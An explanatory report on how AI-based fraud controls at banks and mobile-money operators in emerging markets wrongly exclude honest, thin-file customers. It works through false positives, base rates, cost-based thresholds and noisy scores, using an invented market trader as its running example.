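# AI-Driven Fraud Defences and the Exclusion of Legitimate Customers in Emerging Markets

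## What the defences are and whom they can shut out

Banks and mobile-money operators in low- and middle-income countries use a growing set of controls against fraud. Software checks faces and documents when a customer opens an account and scores payments for risk as they happen. Banks and police freeze accounts that may hold stolen money. Criminals' use of artificial intelligence has given firms and regulators a reason to tighten these controls. They also stop some honest people, probably more often those with little money, few identity documents or a short financial history. It is hard to say how much more often, because firms that know their own error rates seldom publish them.

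Much of the finance in emerging markets runs on mobile money. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), a survey by the mobile operators' association GSMA, defines mobile money as a service for sending and receiving payments by phone. The service must be open to people without a bank account, and it must have agents, often small shopkeepers, who turn cash into a phone balance and back. A bank's own app does not count. The industry had 2.3 billion registered accounts in 2025, about half of them in Sub-Saharan Africa, and customers used 593 million in a given month. Almost 190 million adults had no other formal account in 2024, so they would have to go back to cash if an operator blocked their mobile money account.

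### One customer and four controls

This section describes real fraud controls as an invented customer would meet them. She sells vegetables at a market in a provincial town, and has a prepaid SIM card, a worn identity card and a brother who works abroad and sends money home.

Her first obstacle is opening the account. The law requires the operator to establish who she is, and both this duty and the checks involved are called know-your-customer, or KYC. They are part of wider anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require financial firms to detect, report and block criminal money. Many countries allow lighter checks for a tiered account, whose low limits rise as the holder supplies more proof of identity. Even so, an agent may photograph her card and her face. Software then looks for signs of forgery, compares the two pictures and runs a liveness check, which tests whether the face belongs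 to a live person rather than a photograph, mask or deepfake. These checks should reject a forged card, but they may also reject a scratched card or a genuine face photographed in a dim shop.

Suppose she gets through. Some months later she replaces her phone, and in the same week she sends a new supplier three times her usual sum. A fraud system compares the payment with her past behaviour and with known frauds and gives it a risk score. If the score is above a set threshold, the operator refuses the payment, holds it or passes it to staff. She is a thin-file customer, meaning she has too little recorded history for a model to assess her risk accurately. Vota (2026) argues in *3 Reasons African Mobile Money Programs Have a $1.7 Trillion AI Problem* that the usual triggers (odd timing, unusual amounts, a new device) also describe an honest rural person using the service for the first time.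 The argument, published on an opinion blog, explains how such customers could be flagged, but Vota concedes that no public data exist to test it.

Then a stranger buys several crates from her and pays by phone with money he stole an hour earlier. When the victim's bank traces the money, it finds her account. An account that receives or passes on stolen money is a mule account, whether or not its holder knows. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes gangs that recruit mules through fake job adverts for "financial agents", and many of the recruits don't know they are laundering money. The trader only sold her goods, but she may still face a debit hold, a temporary block on money leaving her account, which can cover the disputed sum or the whole balance. Freezes in Thailand and India have caught honest sellers in this way.

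The last control operates far from the trader. Her brother's transfer reaches her country through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for foreign banks and so connects them to international payments. If that bank decides that her country, or the whole money-transfer industry, carries more AML risk than the business is worth, it can close the accounts without assessing the trader or her brother. This is called de-risking, which means ending or refusing service to a whole class of customers instead of judging the risk of each.

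These events harm her in different ways. A failed identity check excludes her from the service, while a held payment or a frozen account interrupts access she already had. They can also deter people who could use a service, who then give it up or never start, like the neighbour who hears about the freeze and goes back to cash. Deterrence is the hardest to count because there is no record of customers who never came. Fraud deters people too. In Peru, 11% of users who had experienced fraud stopped using digital financial services altogether, according to *Fraud in Digital Finance*, a post from CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion.

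Whether a hold interrupts a customer's access or excludes them depends on their circumstances. A three-week hold is a nuisance for a salaried worker with two bank accounts, but it may put a trader out of business if they buy each morning's stock with the previous day's takings.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a legitimate customer or payment that a control treats as fraudulent, and a false negative is a fraudulent one that it treats as legitimate. Making a control stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

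The false-positive rate is the share of all legitimate cases that a control wrongly flags. If an operator handles 10,000 honest payments and holds 100 of them, the rate is 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are fraud. When it is low, a control with a low false-positive rate can still stop more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraud, accounts for the base rate. A vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" may refer to none of these quantities. Outsiders cannot check these figures for African mobile money. Vota found no published audit of any major operator's AI fraud system that breaks false positives down by gender, place or frequency of use.

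The trader's later troubles fit these definitions less well. When the bank froze her account, it correctly identified the money as stolen but wrongly suspected her. That is a false positive if the bank counts people, but a bank that counts payments will record a success. De-risking has no false-positive rate in the ordinary sense, because the correspondent bank never judged any individual.

### What AI has changed for the fraudster

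AI has mostly made old frauds cheaper and more convincing. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes online black markets that sell "synthetic identity kits" with AI-generated video avatars, cloned voices and biometric data. Ten seconds of recorded speech, for instance from a social media post, can be enough to copy a voice convincingly. A synthetic identity mixes real personal details with invented ones, so some of it matches official records. INTERPOL (2026) reports that criminals in Africa have used such identities to open bank accounts, take out mobile loans and register SIM cards. Language is also less of a barrier. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) describes attackers who use AI to write scam messages suited to local languages and customs.

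Fraudsters use forged documents and deepfaked faces to get past the identity check. They usually use a cloned voice or a well-written message to deceive the victim instead. The identity check doesn't help in that case, because the person sending the money is the real account holder, using her own face and PIN. This is one reason firms that have already tightened account opening go on to score payments for fraud risk and freeze the accounts that receive suspicious ones. Instant payment systems add to the pressure because they leave little time to catch a transfer before the money moves on.

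Much fraud needs no AI. *Avoid banking scams in the age of AI* (Gibson, 2026) gives a prime example, a text message from someone who pretends to be the recipient's child and claims to have a broken phone and a new number. In a SIM swap, a fraudster persuades a phone company's staff to move the victim's number to another SIM card, then takes over the accounts that depend on that number. According to INTERPOL, this fraud in Kenya involved more than 123,000 fraudulent SIMs in 2025 and drained an estimated $3.8 million from mobile wallets. One South American gang got past biometric checks by forging fingerprints with laser equipment.

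### How much fraud there is

Most loss figures count fraud of every kind, and AI's part in them is unknown. *Bank robberies, ATM bombings collapse as criminals go digital* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports one of the better national figures, from Sabric, the South African banks' crime-information centre. Sabric counted R2.4 billion in digital banking claims for 2025, a year with just two bank robberies. This is an industry count and does not separate out AI-driven fraud.

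In a 2026 OECD survey cited by CGAP, close to 70% of 60 jurisdictions saw fraud and scams increase between 2024 and 2025. In Africa, 97% of the countries that answered INTERPOL's survey reported mobile-money fraud. Neither result measures the amount of fraud.

The best-known figure for cybercrime losses in Africa is much less reliable than it looks. INTERPOL states that reported losses on the continent rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, while victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. It cites Microsoft, which credits the World Economic Forum. But the numbers almost exactly match the results of two police operations. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) reported 35,000 victims and nearly $193 million in losses worldwide from Operation Serengeti. The news site CyberScoop gives 87,858 victims and nearly $485 million in losses for the operation's 2025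 successor. The apparent rise is therefore very probably just the difference between the caseloads of two operations, and a single investment scheme in Zambia, with losses of about $300 million, accounts for most of the second operation's total. In the same report, INTERPOL also puts direct damage in 2025 at $5 billion or more, ten times as much, citing the cybersecurity firm Serianu.

INTERPOL's statement that AI enables 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa has a similar problem. The figure is the sum of 47% "occasionally" and 8% "frequently", which look like countries' answers to a question about how often they see AI in their cases. Of the 36 responding countries, 17 and 3 would round to these percentages. If so, just over half of the countries see AI in cybercrime at least occasionally, which is a much weaker claim.

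Global fraud totals come mainly from industry. INTERPOL's estimate of $442 billion for 2025 comes from a Global Anti-Scam Alliance report on scams. The software company Nasdaq Verafin, which CGAP cites, estimates $579 billion for all fraud but attributes only $62 billion of that to scams. The wide gap between the two scam estimates suggests that the organisations are not counting the same thing. INTERPOL also cites an estimate that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as ordinary fraud, but this comes from an analysis of cryptocurrency scams by the firm Chainalysis and may not apply to mobile wallets.

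Figures on AI-enabled fraud tend to come from companies that sell protection against it. *SA a hotbed for AI deepfake fraud, warns LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (Tredger, 2026) cites the company's figure of a 180% yearly rise in attacks, but that figure is global and is weak evidence about South Africa. *AI fraud fears surge in SA* (Tredger, 2026) reports a survey of 200 South African firms for the identity-check company iiDENTIFii. More than half "suspect" or have observed AI-generated attacks, but the survey's wording groups suspected and confirmed cases together.

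However, LexisNexis's sales material also cites the research firm Juniper, which expects one in every 100 failed identity checks in 2026 to contain a deepfake. If that is roughly right, the other 99 failures will have other causes, including honest customers' bad cameras or worn cards.

AI-enabled fraud does happen. In Uganda, a deepfake video of a prominent public figure promoted a fake investment scheme that took more than $2 million before the authorities stepped in. But when a regulator cites a national loss total to justify a strict new control against "AI fraud", that total mostly measures other losses, or at least cannot be shown to measure mainly AI fraud.

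### Scores, rules and orders

Only some of the defences use AI, though public debate tends to call all of them AI. CGAP's *AI and Responsible Finance* lists real-time analysis of user behaviour, detection of forged documents, identification of SIM swaps and liveness checks among the AI tools that technology firms offer to financial providers. In the machine-learned versions, a model learns from past cases which patterns tend to go with fraud and gives each new case a score, rather than applying a test that someone has written down.

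A fixed rule is a test that a person wrote, such as a ban on transfers above a set amount for 24 hours after a SIM change, or a monthly ceiling on a basic account. Rules are easy to explain to customers, but criminals can easily learn them. Vota argues that older rule-based systems cannot keep up with more than 100 billion mobile-money transactions a year, which is the usual argument for replacing them with models. Rules can exclude people as thoroughly as models can. For example, a rule that requires a national identity card excludes everyone who doesn't have one.

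Some defences are government orders, which a firm must follow when a court, the police or a regulator issues them. Nigeria required phone users to link their SIM cards to a national identity number, a rule that did not need a model to score anyone. According to a newspaper headline that INTERPOL cites, which credits the telecoms regulator, the policy "erased" 59.7 million phone lines. Some of those lines surely belonged to fraudsters and many were probably spare or dormant, but the figure does not separate them from the lines of honest people who lacked the number. Orders can also be slow. INTERPOL complains that African banks often could not freeze suspect accounts without a court order, which took weeks or months.

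In practice, these types of defence overlap. A model produces a score, a fixed threshold turns the score into a hold, and a police request may then extend the hold. De-risking fits none of these types well because it is a commercial decision that bank managers make under pressure from AML rules. The trader hears only that "the system" has blocked her, but what she can do depends on who or what made the decision. Her bank can override a score or change its own rule, but it cannot lift a police hold, even if the branch staff know that she runs a legitimate vegetable business.

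## How a risk score becomes a refusal

When an operator blocks the trader's payment to her new supplier, probably no employee has looked at it. The scoring software can stop many honest people even when it works as designed, because fraud is rare and the bank that sets the threshold bears only some of the harm its mistakes cause.

### From signals to a decision

A scoring system starts with signals, the recorded facts about an application or a payment. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, published an artificial dataset of one million applications, modelled on real online applications to a large bank. Each application has 30 signals. The applicant supplies some, such as employment status, and the bank works out others, such as whether the phone number is valid and how many applications have come from the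 same postcode.

Payment checks use different signals. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. Its model uses the amount, the hour, the sender's last 90 days of activity, and whether the device and the recipient are new to the sender. It also uses facts about the recipient's account that a bank can look up in a central directory, including the account's age and any fraud markers from other banks. Some newer systems add links between cases. *Nvidia Wants Banks to Hunt Fraud Rings, Not Just Bad Charges* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, gives the example of a $47 petrol purchase that looks normal until the bank finds the same phone in 60 other disputed charges that week.

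Developers then train a model on past cases labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. A common type, gradient-boosted trees, combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The trained model gives each new case a score, usually between 0 and 1. Jesus and colleagues trained their models on six months of applications and tested them on the next two, because fraudsters change their methods and a model has to work on cases that come after its training data.

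A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person was a fraudster, so it has no true label for the case and cannot learn from its wrongful refusals. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) warn in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* that a bank may make this worse if it trains a new model on its own refusals as though they were confirmed fraud. The new model would repeat the old one's mistakes.

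Finally, the system compares the score with one or more thresholds. A case with a low score passes. If the score is somewhat higher, the system may ask the customer for extra verification, such as a one-time code. A bank may send riskier cases to staff for review and refuse those with the highest scores outright.

Analysts have little time to review instant payments. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for up to 30 minutes during the day and 60 minutes at night. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated what happens when a bank halves its team of six analysts. In their simulator, a payment that nobody reviews in time goes through. Under a rule that held suspicious payments and blocked the most suspicious, the smaller team failed to review 77% of held payments in time. Halving the team cut wrongful refusals over 20 days from 404 to 127, but raised the share of victims' money lost from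 12% to 32%. If unreviewed payments were cancelled by default instead, a staff shortage would presumably cause more wrongful refusals.

Human reviewers also make errors. With the full team, analysts made 361 of the 404 wrongful refusals, and the automatic block made the other 43. This split depends heavily on the assumption that analysts refuse 3% of the honest payments they review.

### Why most flagged customers are honest

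Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 applications, 1% of them fraudulent. Its model catches half of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants. It therefore stops 5,000 of the 10,000 fraudsters and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest applicants. Its precision is 5,000 out of 54,500, or about 9%, and the bank turns away roughly ten honest people for each fraudster it stops.

These numbers are close to those in Jesus and colleagues' data, where between 0.85% and 1.5% of each month's applications were fraudulent. They set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of honest applicants, and the bank in their setting refuses everyone it flags. The best models caught about 55% of the fraud in the artificial data, compared with 75% in the original bank's data. In the example, catching 75% would raise precision only to about 13%, because the same 49,500 honest people would still be flagged.

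Fraud is far rarer among payments. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives fraud rates, by number, of 0.003% for credit transfers and 0.014% for card payments in the second half of 2024. In Brazil, customers contest 0.030% of Pix payments and banks accept 0.0056% as fraud. The true rate is higher, since some victims never report their losses.

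At the accepted Pix rate, a million payments include 56 frauds. The model from the account example would catch 28 of them and stop about 50,000 honest payments, or nearly 1,800 for each fraud caught, which is too many for any payment system to operate. If the bank could cut its false-positive rate fiftyfold, to 0.1%, and still catch half the fraud, it would stop 1,000 honest payments along with the 28 frauds, and precision would still be under 3%.

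A model that is precise in one setting can therefore be imprecise in another. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports a test in which a model flagged 1,331 transactions, of which 1,141 were fraudulent, a precision of 86%. Its false-positive rate was just 0.167%. But fraud made up 3.4% of the test transactions, hundreds of times the Pix rate. With the same error rates, a million Pix payments would produce about 16 correct flags and 1,667 wrong ones, a precision below 1%. The model also missed 72% of the fraud in the test, and catching more of it would have meant more false alarms.

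### The threshold that costs the bank least

A bank can choose its threshold by comparing the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a case is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the bank refuses the case, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it accepts the case, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Refusal is cheaper when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

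p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is the standard reference for setting a decision threshold from the costs of each kind of error. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the bank $2 in lost fees and staff time, and a missed fraud costs it $200. The bank minimises its own expected losses by refusing any customer whose probability of fraud is above 2/202, or about 1%. It will therefore refuse a customer who is 98% likely to be honest.

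Now suppose the refusal also costs a legitimate customer $30, perhaps a day's lost trade. If the bank counted that loss, a false positive would cost $32 and the threshold would rise to 32/232, or about 14%. Refusing customers whose probability of fraud is between 1% and 14% saves the bank money, but the legitimate customers among them lose more than the bank saves.

The threshold for stopping a payment also depends on its amount. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a bank pays a fixed cost to investigate any flagged transfer and contact the customer, whether or not the transfer is fraudulent, and that a missed fraud costs the full amount. The bank should then stop a transfer when its probability of fraud exceeds the fixed cost divided by the amount. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10%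 chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs an expected €100 and stopping it costs €10, so the bank should stop it, even though nine out of ten such transfers are legitimate.

This version requires a higher probability of fraud to stop a small payment than a large one. With the same €10 cost, the bank should stop a €20 transfer only if it is more likely than not to be fraudulent. That would help poorer customers, who tend to send small sums, but not if their bank applies one threshold to every payment. Höppner and colleagues leave the customer's inconvenience out of their costs, though they note that a bank could add it.

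The cost formula works only if the score is a real probability, but many scores only rank cases from least to most suspicious. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, warns against reading its fraud model's threshold as a 99.91% chance of fraud. A bank that puts an uncalibrated score into the formula may refuse far more people than it intended.

Many banks instead limit how many honest customers they flag. According to Jesus and colleagues, clients typically set the 5% cap on false positives because a wrongly flagged customer may leave. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) explains that such a cap still implies a cost for wrongful refusals relative to missed fraud. If the cap puts the threshold at a 10% probability of fraud, the bank is acting as if a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a wrongful refusal. With a different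 model, the same cap would imply a different ratio, even if the customers and their losses were the same.

The threshold can also change from week to week. The system in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* recalculates it from recent scores to keep the share of false alarms steady. A payment could therefore pass one week and an identical one with the same score could fail the next because other people's payments had changed, which would be hard to explain to the trader.

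### Who pays for a mistake

Banks leave the customer's loss out of the calculation mainly because they don't bear it, and they may not even see it. *False declines become hidden profit killer for SA banks* (Malinga, 2026) reports an argument from BPC, a payment-technology company, that fraud appears in dispute records and financial statements, but a wrongly declined payment isn't recorded as a loss. The customer uses another card or shops elsewhere, and the bank rarely connects this with the decline.

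BPC's cost estimate is also much less alarming than the article's headline. BPC models a South African bank that wrongly declines 50,000 debit payments a month and loses $160,000 a year in interchange, the fee a card issuer earns on each purchase. The loss is about 27 cents per refusal. At the 0.44% debit fee that BPC quotes, it would be only 13 cents on an average $30 payment. In either case, the bank has little reason to worry about a single declined purchase, even if it mattered a great deal to the customer.

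A wrongful refusal costs the operator more if the customer leaves altogether. Pombal and colleagues explain that the European bank they studied had a 5% ceiling because losing unhappy customers could outweigh the gains from catching fraud. But this incentive protects profitable customers best. A trader who keeps a few dollars in a basic account may earn the operator so little that it would hardly notice if she left. This is an inference from the cost formula, and none of these studies measured it.

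The bank's loss from a missed fraud, the other side of the formula, depends on who is liable. According to the EBA and ECB, customers bore around 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. If customers also bear 85% of the $200 fraud in the earlier example, the bank loses only $30, and its threshold is 2/32, or about 6%. If a reimbursement rule makes the bank bear the whole $200, the threshold falls to 1%. An additional fine of $800 for each missed fraud would lower it to 0.2%.

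Reimbursement helps victims, and fines may be a reasonable response to a careless bank. But both give the bank a reason to refuse more legitimate customers unless wrongful refusals also cost it money.

### When fraud looks more like honest business

So far we have assumed that the model's ability to tell fraud from honest business is fixed. Fraudsters can use AI to reduce it, for example by making a synthetic identity more consistent. To see the effect, suppose that honest applicants' scores form a bell curve and fraudsters' scores form another further to the right, with the same width, as measured by the standard deviation.

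If the average scores of fraudsters and honest applicants are 3 standard deviations apart, a bank that wants to catch 90% of the fraud must set its threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the fraudsters' average, which is 1.72 above the honest average. About 4% of honest applicants score above that threshold. If fraudsters disguise themselves better and the gap narrows to 2 standard deviations, the threshold must fall to 0.72 above the honest average to catch the same share of fraud. About 24% of honest applicants then score above it, even though they have not changed. Among the 990,000 honest applicants in the earlier example, wrongful refusals would rise from about 42,000 to 234,000.

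The bank could keep its false-positive rate at 4%, but it would then catch only 61% of the fraud. Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, so these numbers show the direction of the effect better than its size.

Pombal and colleagues added two invented signals to more than 500,000 real account applications. The signals clearly separated fraudulent from honest applications in one group of applicants but not in the other, as if the second group's fraudsters were better at disguise. Both groups had the same rate of fraud. The fraud-detection models missed more of the fraud in the second group and also flagged more of its honest applicants. Fraudsters who learn to imitate a particular kind of customer can therefore cause more of the real ones to be flagged.

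A better model can reduce both missed fraud and false alarms. If the gap between the average scores of fraudulent and honest applicants widens from 3 to 4 standard deviations, the bank can choose a threshold that catches 95% of the fraud and flags only 1% of honest applicants. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026), a model at JPMorganChase found more fraudulent wire transfers within the same limit on alerts and without flagging a larger dollar value. This suggests a better model rather than just a stricter threshold, but PYMNTS does not report how many honest customers the bank stopped.

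The *PixSim* simulations show that a weak model can refuse far more honest payments than a strong one while victims also lose more money. Zeimarani and colleagues added noise to their model's scores and measured its ranking ability as the chance that a random fraud scores higher than a random honest payment. When this chance was 94%, their hold-and-block rule refused 407 honest payments in 20 days and victims lost 12% of the money at stake. At 82%, it refused 1,954 and victims lost 57%. At 70%, it refused 422,800 and victims lost 55%.

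The last jump happened because so many payments reached the maximum score, and the rule blocked all of them. Under the simulator's assumed costs, the harm from wrongful refusals was then several times the value of the fraud the rule was meant to prevent, so letting every payment through would have been better.

Extra signals do not always improve a model much. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, following links between members of fraud rings raised the number of ring frauds caught from 157 to 170 out of 300, and the false-positive rate also rose very slightly. One difficulty is that 78% of the ring transactions took place before any bank had confirmed the ring existed.

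### What the published figures count

Few sources measure how many legitimate customers these systems stop. The EBA and ECB report has chapters on the level of fraud, its types, customer authentication and losses, but none on legitimate payments that banks refused.

Where error figures do exist, they are easy to misread, because the same mistakes can look rare or common depending on what they are a share of. *SecureBank* reports a test on 56,962 transactions, of which 99 were fraudulent. The model flagged 107 transactions, of which 76 were fraudulent and 31 were legitimate. Those 31 were 0.05% of all legitimate transactions but 29% of the alerts.

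Neither figure is a share of customers. Someone who makes 100 legitimate payments a year, each with a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged, has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that year. This assumes that errors are random. If the same people tend to be flagged, fewer customers will be affected, but some of them will be stopped repeatedly.

Companies' own claims are harder to interpret. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) repeats PayPal's claim that its false-positive rate is below 5%, but does not specify the denominator. For a payment company, that rate would be very poor if it meant 5% of honest payments, but exceptionally good if it meant 5% of alerts. The same paper repeats Mastercard's claim that clients of its scoring product had 30% fewer false declines and detected 20% more fraud. Both would be improvements, but without the starting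 rate of false declines, we cannot tell how many honest payments the clients still declined.

As Malinga explains, BPC assumed that wrongful declines make up 0.5 percentage points of attempted debit payments. It applied this rate equally to South Africa, Ecuador, Malaysia, Morocco and Europe to compare the fees that banks would lose. The figure is therefore not evidence of how often banks in any of these places decline honest payments.

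The 5% figure for account applications is the maximum share of honest applicants that a real bank was willing to refuse, so it is weak evidence of how many people other banks refuse. The Pix simulation produced 404 wrongful refusals from roughly 24 million payments, a rate of about 0.002%. But only about 6% of the payments held for review were victims' transfers, and most of the rest were honest, so far more customers had payments delayed than refused.

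## Why people with thin records score as risky

A fraud model probably misjudges some groups of customers more often than others. An honest person who is poor or new to formal finance can get a high score because her ordinary habits resemble fraud, or because her phone sends none of the data that might clear her. Her short record can also make the score inaccurate, and a bank that refuses people like her may never learn it was wrong. Researchers have measured the effects of short records and of missing outcomes for refused customers, though mostly in lending or in richer countries. The explanations involving habits and phones are inferred mainly from how the models work.

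### Ordinary habits that resemble fraud

Stolen money usually leaves a mule account quickly, so banks look for fast turnover, new accounts and sudden bursts of activity. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses to find mules. Its 280 signals include how often money passes straight through an account, how long the person has been a customer and how the last 7 days of activity compare with the last 180.

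The vegetable trader would do badly on several of these. Her customers pay her by phone, and she withdraws the money the same evening to buy stock. Cash is still a large part of mobile money. Storchi reports that cash deposits made up 21% of the value moved in December 2025, and withdrawals 16%. These totals don't show how soon people withdraw what they receive, but turning a phone balance into cash is one of the service's main purposes.

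Comparing the money an account received in a week with what it received in six months disadvantages anyone with an irregular income. Suppose a bank divides the total from the last 7 days by the total from the last 180. A worker with a salary of $600 a month scores about one-sixth in the week of payday. A farmer who receives nothing for six months and then gets $150 from a relative abroad scores 1, the highest possible value. Anyone who receives money in the first week of having an account also scores 1.

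Long idle periods are normal too, since customers use only about a quarter of registered mobile-money accounts in a given month. But the *2026 Digital Identity Fraud in Africa Report* (2026) by Smile ID, which sells identity checks, describes criminals who leave accounts idle to "age" them before a burst of laundering. Smile ID also lists shared handsets both as an ordinary condition of East African customers and as a pattern it uses to link suspicious attempts. It recommends extra checks when a customer changes phones, though it accepts that many such changes are innocent.

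There is some direct evidence that fraud models flag customers because of innocent coincidences. *PromoGuardian* (2025), a study of discount abuse on a large shopping platform, examined its model's false positives. Most were users who looked like members of a fraud group because they had bought at the same time or placed a few orders with the same shop. Market traders who all pay one wholesaler on the same morning might also look like a fraud group, but nobody has published a test of that.

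A model that weighs many signals together may still treat people with thin records better than a crude rule about turnover. At OCBC, analysts confirmed 89% of the new model's alerts, against 61% under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. If those rates hold for every alert, unconfirmed alerts fell from about 82 a month to about 33. The overall rates do not show whether new customers benefited.

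### What a basic phone cannot send

Many mobile-money customers use USSD, a text-menu service they can reach from any phone by dialling a short code. A smartphone app can send much more data. Banks often build a vendor's software development kit (SDK) into their app. The SDK can report whether the phone is real or simulated, whether someone has tampered with the app and whether a picture came from the live camera. Vota argues that USSD customers are at a disadvantage because 90% of the fraud blocked in 2025 was "triggered by mobile SDK signals".

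That figure comes from Smile ID, which sells such a kit. Vota's wording matches the company's publicity, as in Africa Business' *AI Driving Unprecedented Fraud Scale and Sophistication* (2026). In Smile ID's own report, however, nearly 90% of the checks it rejected for suspected fraud were "caught using mobile SDK integrations", which describes how the checks arrived rather than how the fraud was detected. According to the same report, liveness checks accounted for about 73% of catches, and matching faces and spotting reused ones accounted for another 24%, so most of the fraud was still caught by analysing faces.

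The share of fraud caught through the SDK rose from 15% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2025, while the share of all checks that Smile ID rejected fell from 29% to 22%. The rise seems to reflect clients moving to the SDK more than device data catching far more fraud. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how much worse fraud detection works for people with basic phones. Finding out what device data add would require comparing error rates with and without them.

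There is still good reason to expect customers with thin records to be at a disadvantage. Suppose two customers make the same unusual payment, and each has a 2% chance of being a fraudster on the evidence so far. One uses an app, and her phone passes a device check that fraudsters pass only a fifth as often as honest people. Her probability of fraud falls to about 0.4%. The other uses USSD and stays at 2%. A bank with the 1% threshold from the earlier cost example would allow the first payment and stop the second, although the USSD customer has done nothing more suspicious.

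Some models go further and count the absence of a record as evidence of fraud. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* reports an analysis of synthetic identities by TransUnion, an American credit bureau that sells fraud detection. Identities with no known relatives and no registered vehicle were up to seven times more likely to be synthetic. This may be useful in the United States, but in a country where 80% of honest adults have no registered vehicle, the lack of one can raise the odds of fraud by a factor of at most 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8), even if no fraudster has one. A bank there that used the American weighting would overestimate the risk posed by most of the population.

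Vendors say they have largely dealt with this problem. Socure's *The State of Synthetic Fraud* asserts that models built on pooled fraud reports "no longer add unnecessary friction" for young, underbanked and immigrant customers with few records, but this claim comes from a seller and is about American customers.

Operators also have some data on customers with basic phones. According to Vota, Safaricom watches for SIM swaps on M-Pesa, its mobile-money service in Kenya, and this check works without an app. Smile ID accepts that USSD services cannot enforce face checks and advises firms to compensate with transaction limits, monitoring and compulsory waiting periods. Instead of a refusal, a USSD customer may therefore get a lower transaction limit and a delay, which would not appear in a count of false positives.

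### Scores that are less accurate, not only lower

A short record can make a score too high or too low. The best evidence comes from American mortgages. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million people to estimates of their income and ethnicity, then tested how well a widely used credit score ranked mortgage applicants by their risk of default. As in the Pix simulations, accuracy is the chance of ranking a random bad case as riskier than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

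The result was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Accuracy was also 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest, and 7% lower for ethnic minorities than for others.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether better modelling would close these gaps. They trained separate models for each group and, in another test, gave disadvantaged applicants more weight in the training data, but neither made much difference. About half of the gap came from the contents of the files, because disadvantaged applicants had fewer accounts, shorter histories, more past defaults and less variety in their loans. A lender cannot fix this with a better algorithm if the files lack the necessary information. In their simulation of lending decisions, equally precise scores would have cut the gap in approval rates by up to half.

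Noise can hurt honest people even if it leaves their average score unchanged. In the bell curves from the previous section, honest customers' scores average 0 and fraudsters' average 3. The standard deviation is 1 for customers with long records and 1.5 for those with thin records, because their scores rest on fewer facts. If the bank flags every score above 2, it flags 228 out of 10,000 honest customers with long records and 912 out of 10,000 with thin ones. It also catches only 75% of fraudsters with thin records, compared with 84% of those with long records.

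Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, proved a general result about selection problems such as hiring. If an employer picks fewer than half of the candidates and goes only by estimated quality, the group with the noisier estimates gets more than its share of the places. This helps the group in hiring but hurts it in fraud detection, where the bank stops the people with extreme scores.

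The proof assumes that the decision-maker treats every estimate the same way, regardless of how much data it is based on. A well-designed model would give less weight to a high score based on three transactions than to the same score based on three hundred. The table compares the raw-score rule with rules that account for the noise and flag everyone whose probability of fraud is above the same threshold. It assumes that 1% of each group are fraudsters.

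| The bank flags customers with | Honest people flagged per 10,000, long records | Honest people flagged per 10,000, thin records | Fraud caught, long records | Fraud caught, thin records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a raw score above 2 | 228 | 912 | 84% | 75% |
| a fraud probability above 1% | 668 | 1,587 | 93% | 84% |
| a fraud probability above 4.3% | 228 | 401 | 84% | 60% |
| a fraud probability above 50% | 12 | 5 | 49% | 10% |

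If the bank stays equally strict with everyone else, allowing for the noise more than halves the harm to honest thin-file customers (the first and third rows). A gap remains when the bank stops people at a low probability of fraud, as a bank that bears most fraud losses has reason to do. Above a threshold of about 17%, the gap reverses because the bank seldom has enough evidence to stop a thin-file customer, honest or not. Most of the fraud in that group then gets through.

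Whether noise excludes people depends on the threshold and on how the model treats uncertainty. OCBC's team adjusts its scores where necessary so that 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance of being a mule. That is good practice, but scores can be right on average across all customers and still be too high for those with short records.

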